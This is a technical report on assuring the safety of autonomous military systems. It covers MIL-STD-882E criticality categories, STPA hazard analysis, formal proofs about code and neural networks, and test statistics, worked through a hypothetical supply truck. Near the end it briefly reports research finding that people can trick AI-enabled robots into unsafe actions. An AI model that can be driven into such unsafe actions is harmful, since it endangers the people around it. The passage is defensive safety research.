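|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software alone decides whether to stop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | A separate stop device has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A person must confirm each move, and there are redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Software offers safety advice, but no mishap follows if people ignore it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
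| 5. No safety impact | Software keeps the list of food and water | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the truck's software alone detects people, plans the path and works the brakes, and nobody can intervene in time, the software falls in software control category 1. Because the truck can kill a person it hits, the software criticality index is also 1.

Adding an independent stop function, such as a bumper-mounted scanner with its own processor that applies the brakes when anything comes too close, moves the truck to category 2, but the index stays at 1. The device makes the soldiers safer without reducing the amount of software analysis required. It would change the index only if the worst outcome were Critical, such as a crushed foot.

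Finally, if the truck halts whenever people may be near and moves on only after a person presses a button, its software can fall into category 3, which lowers the index to 2. Category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each defined hazardous condition, so the button alone is not enough. Confirming each move also takes a lot of work. If each of the four trucks meets soldiers 30 times a day, someone has to make 120 confirmations a day, and these add little protection if that person sees only what the detector has marked on the screen.

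Reducing the possible harm can lower the software's criticality more than adding human oversight does. A 30-kilogram cart at walking pace, whose worst likely accident would cause a bruised leg and a lost day of work, has a criticality index of 3 even if it is fully autonomous.

Category 2 also includes software that displays safety information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent a mishap. If the supervisor relies on a screen to warn him that a truck is about to hit someone, the program that draws the alert has an index of 1, the same as the brake code. This is reasonable because a frozen alert can be as deadly as a failed brake.

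The category assumes that the operator has enough time to respond. (The 2012 text states this backwards, as an assumption that the time available "does not exceed" the time required.) The supervisor needs 28 metres to stop the truck by radio. If the detector usually detects people at 25 metres, the alert reaches him too late to be a safeguard, and the truck belongs in category 1 regardless of how the design documents classify it.

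### What the index demands

The index determines the *level of rigor*, the amount of analysis and testing the software must undergo. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programmes guidance on applying these requirements.

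Completing this work shows that people looked for foreseeable hazards and checked the software against them, but it does not establish how often the software will fail. Two systems for detecting people could both undergo every task for index 1, and one might still miss a soldier once in 1,000 encounters and the other once in 40,000. The Department of Defense warns that the criticality matrix looks like the risk matrix but "is not an assessment of risk".

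If a programme leaves the work undone, the standard assigns a default risk level: High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager must then document a choice between funding the missing work and preparing a formal request for someone to accept the risk. For High and Serious risks, a user representative must also agree. The default level penalises the programme for not assessing the software, and the actual risk may be higher or lower.

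Under an optional appendix, analysts grade each defect they find by how many safeguards remain. Suppose the truck's detector labels prone soldiers as debris. The defect is a High risk if nothing else can stop the truck, Serious with one working independent safeguard, Medium with two and Low with three. The bumper scanner, which left the criticality index unchanged, counts as a safeguard here if it detects prone soldiers itself.

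The scheme also has a contractual weakness. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. These include the tables above and a "systematic analysis process" for finding hazards, but they do not prescribe a technique. The detailed hazard analyses, including the one that identifies which software functions matter for safety, are optional tasks that the government must name individually. A truck builder could therefore comply with a short list of obvious hazards that omits the prone soldier.

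### Finding hazards when nothing has failed

With traditional techniques, an analyst mostly looks for possible failures, such as a burst brake line or a camera losing power, and traces their consequences. This works well for hardware but can miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Two examples are the prone soldier and the boat that tried to stay 80 metres from the towboat pulling it.

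System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts follow four steps to identify circumstances in which a command, or the lack of one, would be dangerous, whether or not any component has failed.

Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the truck, these might be a soldier's death or injury, the destruction of the truck, and an infantry company running out of water or ammunition. If they left out the last of these, the analysis would favour a truck that never leaves the supply point. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the truck moving toward a person who is within its stopping distance, or standing still under fire.

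Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. The truck's path planner commands the brakes and steering, using information about the track from the detector. The supervisor commands the planner by radio, using the information on his screen. Above him are the commander who sets the route and the office that issues software updates. Each controller acts on a model of the situation, which may be wrong.

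In the third step, analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts.

| How a command can be unsafe | Path planner | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Does not brake for a prone soldier | Orders no stop because he is watching another truck |
| Given when it does harm | Drives off while a soldier is unloading | Orders a stop under shellfire |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Starts braking with less than 8 metres left | Orders a restart before the soldier has stepped clear |
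| Ended too soon or continued too long | Releases the brake when a crouching soldier drops out of view | Keeps trucks halted until the company runs out of water |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the planner could release the brake too soon after a soldier walks in front of the truck. The truck stops correctly, but the soldier then hears shots and drops flat. The detector no longer reports a person, so the planner's model of the track changes from "occupied" to "clear" and the truck moves forward, even though no part has failed. The designers can then require that a person who vanishes at close range still counts as present until another sensor shows that the ground is empty. That requirement would protect the soldier even if the detector never learned to recognise prone people.

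For the uncrewed boat, the second prompt would have had the analyst ask when a command to move away from nearby objects does harm. One answer, easy to see in hindsight, is when the boat is tied to one of them, but an analyst at a desk still has to think of towing. STPA does not prove that the list of situations is complete or assign a probability to any of them. It produces a set of requirements to build and test against, and it can do so before any code is written, when changes are easy to make.

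### Failures in teams of people and machines

STPA puts people and software in the same diagram but does not directly assess whether one can make up for the other's weaknesses. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) adapts a design method for that purpose. It was written for the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which certifies Navy weapons as safe. The paper pairs 31 possible root causes of failure with at least 15 functions of a weapon, which gives NOSSA's evaluators at least 465 combinations to consider. Some do not involve the learning algorithm. In one example, a ship downloads new data for a weapon over a poor connection, and the crew believes that a corrupted file is sound.

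Interdependence analysis breaks a job into small tasks and lists the abilities that each task needs. The analyst then colours a table to show how well each team member can supply each ability. Green means able to do it, yellow means not perfectly reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. The analyst also asks whether the partners can observe, predict and direct each other's actions. If a task has only one workable path, it has no backup and therefore has a single point of failure.

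Nagy and Miller apply the method to a fictional mission in which two robots carry hazardous packages through a town to one recipient. Their interface lets a user serve as a backup to the robots at several stages by taking manual control, checking the recipient visually, canceling the delivery, or switching from machine learning to a conventional method of recognition or navigation. The case illustrates the method but does not test it, because nobody compared the failures the method identified with those that occurred in a real system.

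Two rows of such a table for the supply truck expose a problem. For "recognise a prone soldier", the detector is red and the supervisor is yellow, because he can recognise one on the screen if he is looking. For "stop within 15 metres", the brake code is green and the supervisor is red, because he needs 28 metres. The team seems to have both abilities, but the supervisor cannot stop in time after recognising the soldier, and the brake code, which could stop in time, does not recognise him. A designer who reads the rows separately would miss this. The colours are also subjective, as the two acknowledge, and a generous analyst could colour the supervisor green throughout.

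Their discussion of error rates needs similar care because it does not separate the kinds of error. They imagine an algorithm that correctly identifies its object 90 per cent of the time and has to tell a missile launcher from a church steeple and a hospital tower. They treat the remaining 10 per cent as the likelihood of targeting a church or hospital, although some of those errors would be launchers that the algorithm missed. For safety, analysts need the rate of each kind of error, which a single accuracy figure does not give.

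### Why machine learning strains the scheme

The level-of-rigor tasks assume that engineers write down what the software must do, design it to meet those requirements, and implement the design in code that a reviewer can read. The truck's brake control and person detector both have an index of 1, but only the brake control fits this description.

A requirement such as "detect people in the truck's path" is too vague to build from, so developers mostly specify what the software should detect through the labelled pictures they collect. If the collection contains 200,000 pictures of people standing or walking and none of anyone lying down, the developers have in effect left prone soldiers out of the specification. No written requirement records the omission, so a reviewer who reads only documents will not find it.

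Reading the code helps even less. The program that runs a neural network (the usual machine-learning component for images) mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a reviewer can confirm that it does so correctly. But what the network recognises depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that training sets. None of them stands for "prone soldier", and retraining on new pictures may change them all, so a review of the old version is of little use in assessing the new one.

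Structural coverage has the same limitation. It measures how much of a program's code a set of tests has exercised. Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, demands a strict form called *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) for the most critical software. Testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the truck brakes if a person is present and in its path, or if the supervisor has ordered a stop. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests suffice:

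1. Person present, in the path, no stop order: the truck brakes.
2. No person present, everything else as in test 1: it does not brake.
3. Person present but not in the path, no stop order: it does not brake.
4. As in test 3, but with a stop order: it brakes.

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the person's presence, 1 and 3 only in the person's position, and 3 and 4 only in the stop order. If a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and", test 2 or 3 will expose it. Because the code contains the decision, testers learn something about the truck's behaviour by exercising the code.

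Running a single photograph of an empty field through a typical neural network executes almost every line of its code. Where the program checks whether a number is negative, thousands of numbers pass and thousands fail, so this one picture gives nearly complete coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random ones makes the detector useless but hardly changes the coverage. Full coverage of this code can help uncover ordinary programming errors, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the truck will recognise a soldier.

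Engineers also cannot test every possible input. A grey picture only 10 pixels wide and 10 high, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^100 possible versions, a number with 241 digits. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, conclude that exhaustive testing is almost impossible even for small systems, and that existing methods of code analysis cannot assess a trained system. They infer that machine-learning functions have "an inherent lack of safety". A lack of assurance would be more accurate, because a detector can be very good even if these methods cannot show it. Engineers therefore need evidence from tests with realistic pictures and, for some properties, from mathematical proof.

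### The Navy specialists' remedy

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend giving machine learning less authority because the code analysis for index 1 cannot be completed meaningfully. For a function that could kill someone and that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information, they consider category 3 the safest achievable. The index is then 2, which does not require code analysis. Nagy and Miller similarly argue that involving a person lowers the function's criticality, so no code check is required.

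A truck that needs someone's confirmation and has redundant safeguards is probably safer, and lowering the software's authority removes one task that nobody can perform properly. But Index 2 still requires an analysis of the design, which may be nearly as hard. Nagy and Sivapragasam's own paper lists as an open question what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a network that even its developer barely understands.

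It also gives programme managers an incentive to add a nominal supervisor. A supervisor who approves whatever the detector proposes changes the index but has little effect on what happens on the track. An evaluator could guard against this by requiring evidence that the supervisor catches a stated share of the detector's errors, but the matrix does not require such a figure.

The Navy specialists do not rely on reduced authority alone. They propose new templates for hazard analysis and a set of level-of-rigor tasks designed for machine learning, and they ask developers whether a conventional technique would do the job. That last question is cheap and often useful. The truck's bumper scanner needs no training data to notice that something is in the way. (It will also stop for tall grass, which is why the truck has a detector at all.)

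If the programme cannot complete the tasks for index 1, MIL-STD-882E already allows it to leave the detector in category 1 or 2, record its contribution as a High risk and ask the responsible official to accept it. This is less comfortable than reclassifying the detector because it has a nominal supervisor, but the official would at least know that evidence is missing, which reclassification would hide.

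### Standards under revision

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) found no guidance on how to analyse the safety of machine-learning functions. In February of that year, the Pentagon decided to set up a working group on the standard, MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group's technical team had identified 62 gaps and that the group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting civil standards. The Air Force would publish a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in increments, but only if the group recommended it and a Pentagon standards council approved.

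The group has completed a smaller amendment, Change 1, issued in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. A month later, Hales's *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (2023) set out steps towards a first draft of 882F. 882F does not appear to have been issued. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, still listed the amended 882E as current in June 2026, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May. A detector entering development now will therefore be graded under a scheme written in 2012.

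Civil standards could fill some of the gaps. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues for using the car industry's functional safety standard in military projects because the military standard defines few specific measures for each level of risk. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily the driver or others involved could avoid the harm. A truck with an empty cab has no driver to avoid the harm, which raises the grade. Like the military standard, ISO 26262 was written mainly for conventional software and electronics, so it does not solve the problem of reading a neural network.

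SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft expects engineers to specify, check and control training data, much as older standards expect them to do with requirements. Its first edition is meant for components that finish learning before they enter service. The standard was still a draft in 2025, though a final version may have appeared since. If the truck's developers followed such a process, they would have to write down which postures the pictures must cover, and they could then see that prone soldiers were missing. This would still be evidence about how they developed the detector, and they would need tests to learn how often it fails.

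### When AI writes the code

AI can also write ordinary code, such as the truck's brake control. Unlike a neural network's weights, this code is readable, and every level-of-rigor task applies to it. The difficulty is reviewing so much of it. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), tools that began with short snippets now generate nearly complete applications and can also write the test suites. If a tool writes 5,000 lines in an afternoon and a careful reviewer checks 200 lines an hour, the review takes 25 hours.

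The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved on 31 August, requires human approval for safety-critical changes. It also classes all AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Reviewers have to look explicitly for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs before the code is merged into the rest of the program.

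Tests that an AI tool writes are subject to the same review, because a tool that misinterprets a requirement may write both faulty code and a test that the code passes. If the tool takes "stop for people" to mean only people standing up, the brake logic and its test will both ignore the prone soldier, and the code will pass. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a tool is found to make a particular kind of mistake, the Department of War can use these records to find other programs with the same problem.

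For capabilities that use AI, such as the truck's detector, the instruction separately requires the responsible organisation to determine the risks of the specific use, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them in operation. This comes closer to a failure rate than MIL-STD-882E does, because a benchmark can be a number. But the instruction does not set a passing score, and how informative a score is depends on which situations the benchmark includes.

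Software funded from the Pentagon's research and prototyping budgets is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Prototypes can also hurt people. The YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026 was a prototype, although nothing published suggests that AI wrote its autopilot. Where a contract invokes MIL-STD-882E, the standard does apply during prototyping, and it requires the responsible authority to accept the risk of a known hazard before a test exposes people to it.

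## Mathematical proof about code and neural networks

A formal proof shows that every possible behaviour of a system model satisfies a written property, if the stated assumptions hold. Tests, by contrast, only sample a program's behaviour. Reviews of design and code depend on how carefully people read, whereas a computer can usually check each step of a proof. People still choose the model, the property and the assumptions, and they can get any of these wrong.

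### A stop order that always wins

Suppose the supply truck's drive software stores one yes-or-no value, *halted*, and runs these steps ten times a second:

1. If a stop order has arrived, set *halted* to yes.
2. Otherwise, if a restart order has arrived, set *halted* to no.
3. Send power to the motor only if the path planner requests it and *halted* is no.

The property to prove is that once a stop order arrives, the motor gets no power until a restart order arrives. When the stop order arrives, step 1 sets *halted* to yes before step 3 runs, so the motor gets no power in that cycle. If *halted* is yes at the end of a cycle and the next cycle brings no restart order, *halted* stays yes and the motor again gets no power. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle until a restart order arrives.

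As with the detector's pictures, nobody could test every case, because the three yes-or-no inputs (stop, restart and the planner's request) allow 8^600 different sequences in one minute of driving. If a programmer had put step 3 first, the motor would get power for one more cycle, a tenth of a second in which the truck can travel 0.8 metres. A tester could easily overlook so short a delay, but the error would make the first part of the proof fail.

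The proof assumes that the processor works correctly and that no other program overwrites *halted*. It remains valid if an enemy jams the radio, because the stop order then never arrives. It covers only the motor, so the property still holds if the truck rolls downhill into a soldier with its power off.

The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows how much can depend on an assumption. Officials assumed that the system would run for less than eight hours at a time. An engineer could have correctly proved, under that assumption, that the range gate would never shift far enough to lose a target. But the engineer would have had to write down the eight-hour limit, and someone could then have compared it with how long crews in Saudi Arabia were running the system.

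### Verified software on a helicopter

The best-known military trial of formal proof is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It tried to remove the coding errors that let attackers take over vehicles (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). Researchers worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. At the start, a "red team" of professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, crashed its operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

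The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved three main properties. The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or write memory it should not. It discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender. The motor controller also eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter. This last property sets no deadline, so the truck's software could satisfy it and still take ten seconds to act on a stop order, during which the truck would drive another 80 metres.

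In the second phase, the computer that handled communications and flight plans ran seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers had proved that its code matches its specification. seL4 divided the computer into two partitions, one for the verified code and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. The red team had another six weeks and administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. They also failed to break into either aircraft remotely. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In a later demonstration, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera preloaded with malware could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

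HACMS also included ground vehicles. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* lists an autonomous Heavy Equipment Transporter, a large Army truck, among the platforms on which teams installed seL4-based software.

Six weeks of failed attacks alone would be modest evidence, since a better team might have succeeded. The proofs are stronger evidence because they show why whole classes of attack cannot work, but they depend on assumptions, including that the hardware is correct. They also concern security more than safety. A supply truck with all three properties would still run over the prone soldier its detector had labeled "debris", because the verified code would pass that label to the planner unchanged. The partitions do improve safety directly, since an accidental crash in the camera program cannot also crash the brake code.

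CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, still had bugs after its developer proved that it translates correctly. John Regehr, a researcher who tests compilers with randomly generated programs, reported 325 bugs in various compilers in 2011, including some in CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, which the proof had assumed was correct. Six processor-years of testing found no bugs of the kind Regehr had found in the middle stages of every other compiler he tested; CompCert's middle stages were verified.

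The main obstacle is the labor that proofs require. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took 11 more person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. At that rate, proving 5,000 lines of brake code correct would take five or six person-years. Other verified programs needed less effort per line, and tools may have improved since 2017, but Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying everything. They recommend verifying the parts that the rest depends on and writing the code and its proof together.

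### Proof on a network of two neurons

A neural network is also a program, so engineers can in principle prove things about it. They usually try to prove that every input in a region X produces an output in a set Y. A solver looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. The property is proved if the solver shows that no counterexample exists, and any counterexample it finds is a specific failure for the engineers to fix.

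Suppose a tiny network sets the truck's speed *y*, in metres per second, from the distance *x*, in metres, to the nearest object. Its two neurons, *a* and *b*, each replace a negative result with zero:

a = max(0, x − 2)

b = max(0, x − 6)

y = a − b

The property is that the speed is at most 5 at every distance from 0 to 10 metres. One method is to compute bounds. Over this range, *a* lies between 0 and 8 and *b* between 0 and 4, so *y* cannot exceed 8 − 0 = 8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, although *a* reaches 8 only at 10 metres, where *b* is 4.

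The solver can tighten the result by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x is at most 6, then b = 0 and a is at most 4, so y is at most 4.
- If x is more than 6, both neurons are positive and y = (x − 2) − (x − 6) = 4.

The speed therefore never exceeds 4, and the property holds for every distance in the range. If the engineers had required a speed of at most 3, the solver could have returned x = 6 as a counterexample.

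Each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce up to 2^300 cases, a 91-digit number. Solvers therefore use *branch and bound*. They compute bounds, split only the cases where the bounds are too loose, and discard each case as soon as they settle it.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2025 competition

Researchers showed in 2017 that such proofs were possible for networks with a real purpose, using the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the test set, which is still in use. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which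 makes 186 questions. The original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per question.

Each of these proofs covers the advice for one moment, but whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how they move afterwards. Some tools can include a vehicle's motion in the analysis, which engineers call *closed-loop* verification. The truck needs this too, because a truck limited to 5 metres per second near an object could still hit it.

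Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which used widely varying networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample.

| Test set | Network | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 weights | Does the advisory stay correct across a region of flight situations? |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 weights | Does the label stay the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255? |
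| Simplified object detector | Pictures of 52 by 52 pixels | Does at least one box still find the object after small changes? |
| Indoor camera | Up to 7.4 million weights | Does the label stay the same if the camera moves 0.01 millimetres? |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million weights | Does the label change if one pixel, or every pixel, changes slightly? |

Proofs about large networks are therefore possible when the question is narrow enough. At full speed, the supply truck's camera moves 0.01 millimetres in about a millionth of a second. The transformers had been cut down to make them easier to verify. They classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, so a proof that their answers are stable is of little use.

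Solvers also make mistakes. Under the strict scoring rule, the organisers counted 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool that searches by sampling and is not meant to prove anything. Under a rule that tolerated differences of one millionth, the count rose to 495. The winner had none under either rule. The organisers tried the second rule because rounding could make the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware. A property proved on a server may therefore fail by a tiny margin on the truck's own processor. Kaulen and colleagues want solvers eventually to produce proofs, so that others can check a result that no counterexample exists.

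### No formula for a person in the road

The property of the speed network was easy to write because its input is a distance. For the truck's detector, the engineers want something like "for every picture with a person in the road, the output is *person*". Nobody can define that set of pictures by a formula over pixel values, and such a formula would make the detector almost unnecessary.

Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead. For example, they take one picture of a soldier and prove that the network's label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. This rules out some failures from sensor noise or subtle tampering. But if the soldier takes half a step to the left, pixels along his outline change from uniform to background, perhaps by 100, and the proof does not cover the new picture.

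Distribution shift, a difference between the developers' data and the conditions in which the truck operates, mostly involves these larger changes. Snow, for example, changes almost the whole picture. If the developers proved robustness around every picture in a collection without prone soldiers, the proof would not cover prone soldiers. Adding a picture of a prone soldier might not help, since the solver could prove that the detector classifies him as debris under every small change to that picture.

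Some of the competition's test sets define the region differently. In one, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other numbers vary the surroundings. The solver then checks a range of distances and surroundings instead of changes to individual pixels. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a generator trained without pictures of prone soldiers is unlikely to produce any.

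Engineers can also state the safety property in terms of a simpler sensor's readings. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller in two. A large model interprets pictures and instructions and sends a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives readings from a safety sensor, such as laser distances, and chooses the movement. The solver examines only the small network, but it checks that the network's behaviour is safe for every list of numbers the large model could send, so a hallucination in the large model does not invalidate the proof.

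For an indoor robot with 11 laser distances, the solver certified 78.9 per cent of the possible inputs in about 25 minutes. Elsewhere, a runtime check replaces unsafe movements. The guarantee is probabilistic, with a target of at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region being unsafe, at 99.99 per cent confidence. That figure is a share of possible inputs, and a robot may meet some inputs far more often than others. Corsi and colleagues therefore derive the bound

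violation rate ≤ 0.005 × D × 0.789,

where D measures how heavily the robot's time is concentrated on particular inputs. If it meets all inputs equally often, D is 1 and the bound is about 0.4 per cent. If it meets some of them ten times as often as that, the bound is about 4 per cent.

In simulation, the robots had no safety violations with the runtime check on. On a physical robot, a variant of the system had no collisions in 18 runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 per cent with the check off. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A robot that collides in 15 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 18 runs without a collision. The check can also lower the success rate, which fell from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent for the simulated indoor robot with one large model.

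The approach leaves out requirements that depend on understanding a scene, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table. The sensor can also miss obstacles. If the supply truck's laser scans horizontally half a metre above the ground, its beams pass over a prone soldier. The readings show a clear track, so the truck would hit him without violating the proved property.

### SAFRON and robots that follow spoken orders

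Foundation models, which are large general-purpose trained models, let robots follow instructions in ordinary language. A supervisor could tell an autonomous truck to take water to the second platoon but keep off the ridge. An engineer would then have to specify what the supervisor meant as well as what a person looks like.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, invited research on how far anyone can assure that such robots do only what people direct and intend. Military Aerospace's *Wanted* (2024) reported the call in October. DARPA wrote that existing network verifiers had worked in narrow cases but "do not scale" to the largest models. Each award of $100,000 to $300,000 would fund about one person's work for at most 12 months, compared with the 11 person-years spent on proving seL4. DARPA also welcomed negative results, such as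 a proof that some short instruction can always make a certain kind of robot misbehave. DARPA lists the project as under way.

The results published so far include arguments for safeguards and statistical methods. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions and that the robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, which acknowledges SAFRON's support for the work, Ravichandran warns that even reasonable instructions can lead to harm. For example, an order to move a truck forward two metres would be dangerous if someone were lying in front of it.

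SAFRON also funded a method for predicting when a robot is about to fail at its task. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to score the risk of failure from a foundation model's internal values. The method uses earlier successful runs to set the alarm threshold, which is reliable only if those runs resemble the robot's later use. To prepare for distribution shift, the method adds runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions.

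The method was tested on a physical robot arm with two foundation models, using a score that balances missed failures against false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over a range of alarm settings, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with the other. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 respectively, but it would be useless because it would stop every task.

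## Tests in simulation, on ranges and in flight

Nobody can write a formula that defines "a person in the road", so engineers have to run an autonomous truck and count how often it fails to stop for a person. If they count no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how long they tested, in what conditions, and whether the truck still runs the software they tested.

### What a clean record can prove

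Suppose the truck fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). Testers usually rule out any rate that would have given their clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 makes λn about 3, so

failure rate ≤ 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

Under the statistical *rule of three*, the army would have to run its trucks for about three million hours without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill at most one soldier per million hours. A hundred trucks running nonstop would take more than three years to reach that total.

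The rule also works per encounter. The table gives the number of encounters that testers need to support each of three claims, and how long four trucks would take to reach that number at 30 encounters each per day. For comparison, the human drivers in the example strike a soldier once in 20,000 encounters.

| Claim: at most one strike in | Encounters needed if there are no strikes | Encounters needed if there is one strike | Days for four trucks, no strikes |
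|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 encounters | 3,000 | 4,700 | 25 |
| 20,000 encounters | 60,000 | 95,000 | 500 |
| 40,000 encounters | 120,000 | 190,000 | 1,000 |

In practice the testers would use dummies. A single strike does not invalidate the claim if the software stays unchanged, but it lengthens the test by more than half.

Such a test can easily fail a good truck. A truck that strikes a soldier once in 40,000 encounters is twice as safe as the drivers, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 60,000 encounters without a strike. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to be about 28 times as safe as the drivers. A longer test that tolerates a few strikes is less likely to fail a good truck, but a programme manager has to find the time for it.

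### Assumptions behind the rule

The test conditions must resemble those of use. Suppose the truck hits every prone soldier in its path, but the testers use only standing dummies. The truck could complete 60,000 test encounters without hitting one. If one in 500 of the soldiers it meets in battle is lying on the track, it will hit someone at least once in every 500 encounters on average, 40 times the rate that the test seemed to rule out. More tests with standing dummies would not reveal this. As the Department of Defense points out in its 2025 guidebook, repeating a test under identical conditions measures how much the system's behavior varies under those conditions, but not how it behaves under others.

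All the hours must also come from the same version of the software, because a change can introduce a fault that earlier testing could not have exposed.

If testers overlook half of the failures, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated limit. They are likely to notice when a truck runs over a dummy, but a truck that stopped for a rock beside the dummy appears to have passed. The Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation" for this problem, meaning tools inside the system that record what it perceived and how it reached its decision. Its example is a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but has learned to stop for a certain shade of red.

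The rule of three also assumes a constant failure rate. The Patriot's clock error did little harm in the first eight hours after a restart but made the system lose its target after 20 hours. A thousand eight-hour tests could all have succeeded, and the rule of three would have put the failure rate below one per 2,600 hours, even though the system failed every time it ran for a day. When the failure probability changes during a mission, testers have to measure it separately at each stage, which takes even longer.

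### Two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, justify using a failure rate for software even though software does not wear out. A program's answer to a given input is either right or wrong, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so wrong answers also occur unpredictably.

The two NASA researchers then calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take about 114 years. Testers would also need more than one failure to estimate the failure rate well.

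Developers can try to save time by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method, called reliability growth modelling, to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

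Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need about 16 months to check a program that receives one input a day. Flight-control software and the truck's drive software both receive ten or more inputs a second, and a computer already working at full speed cannot run either program much faster.

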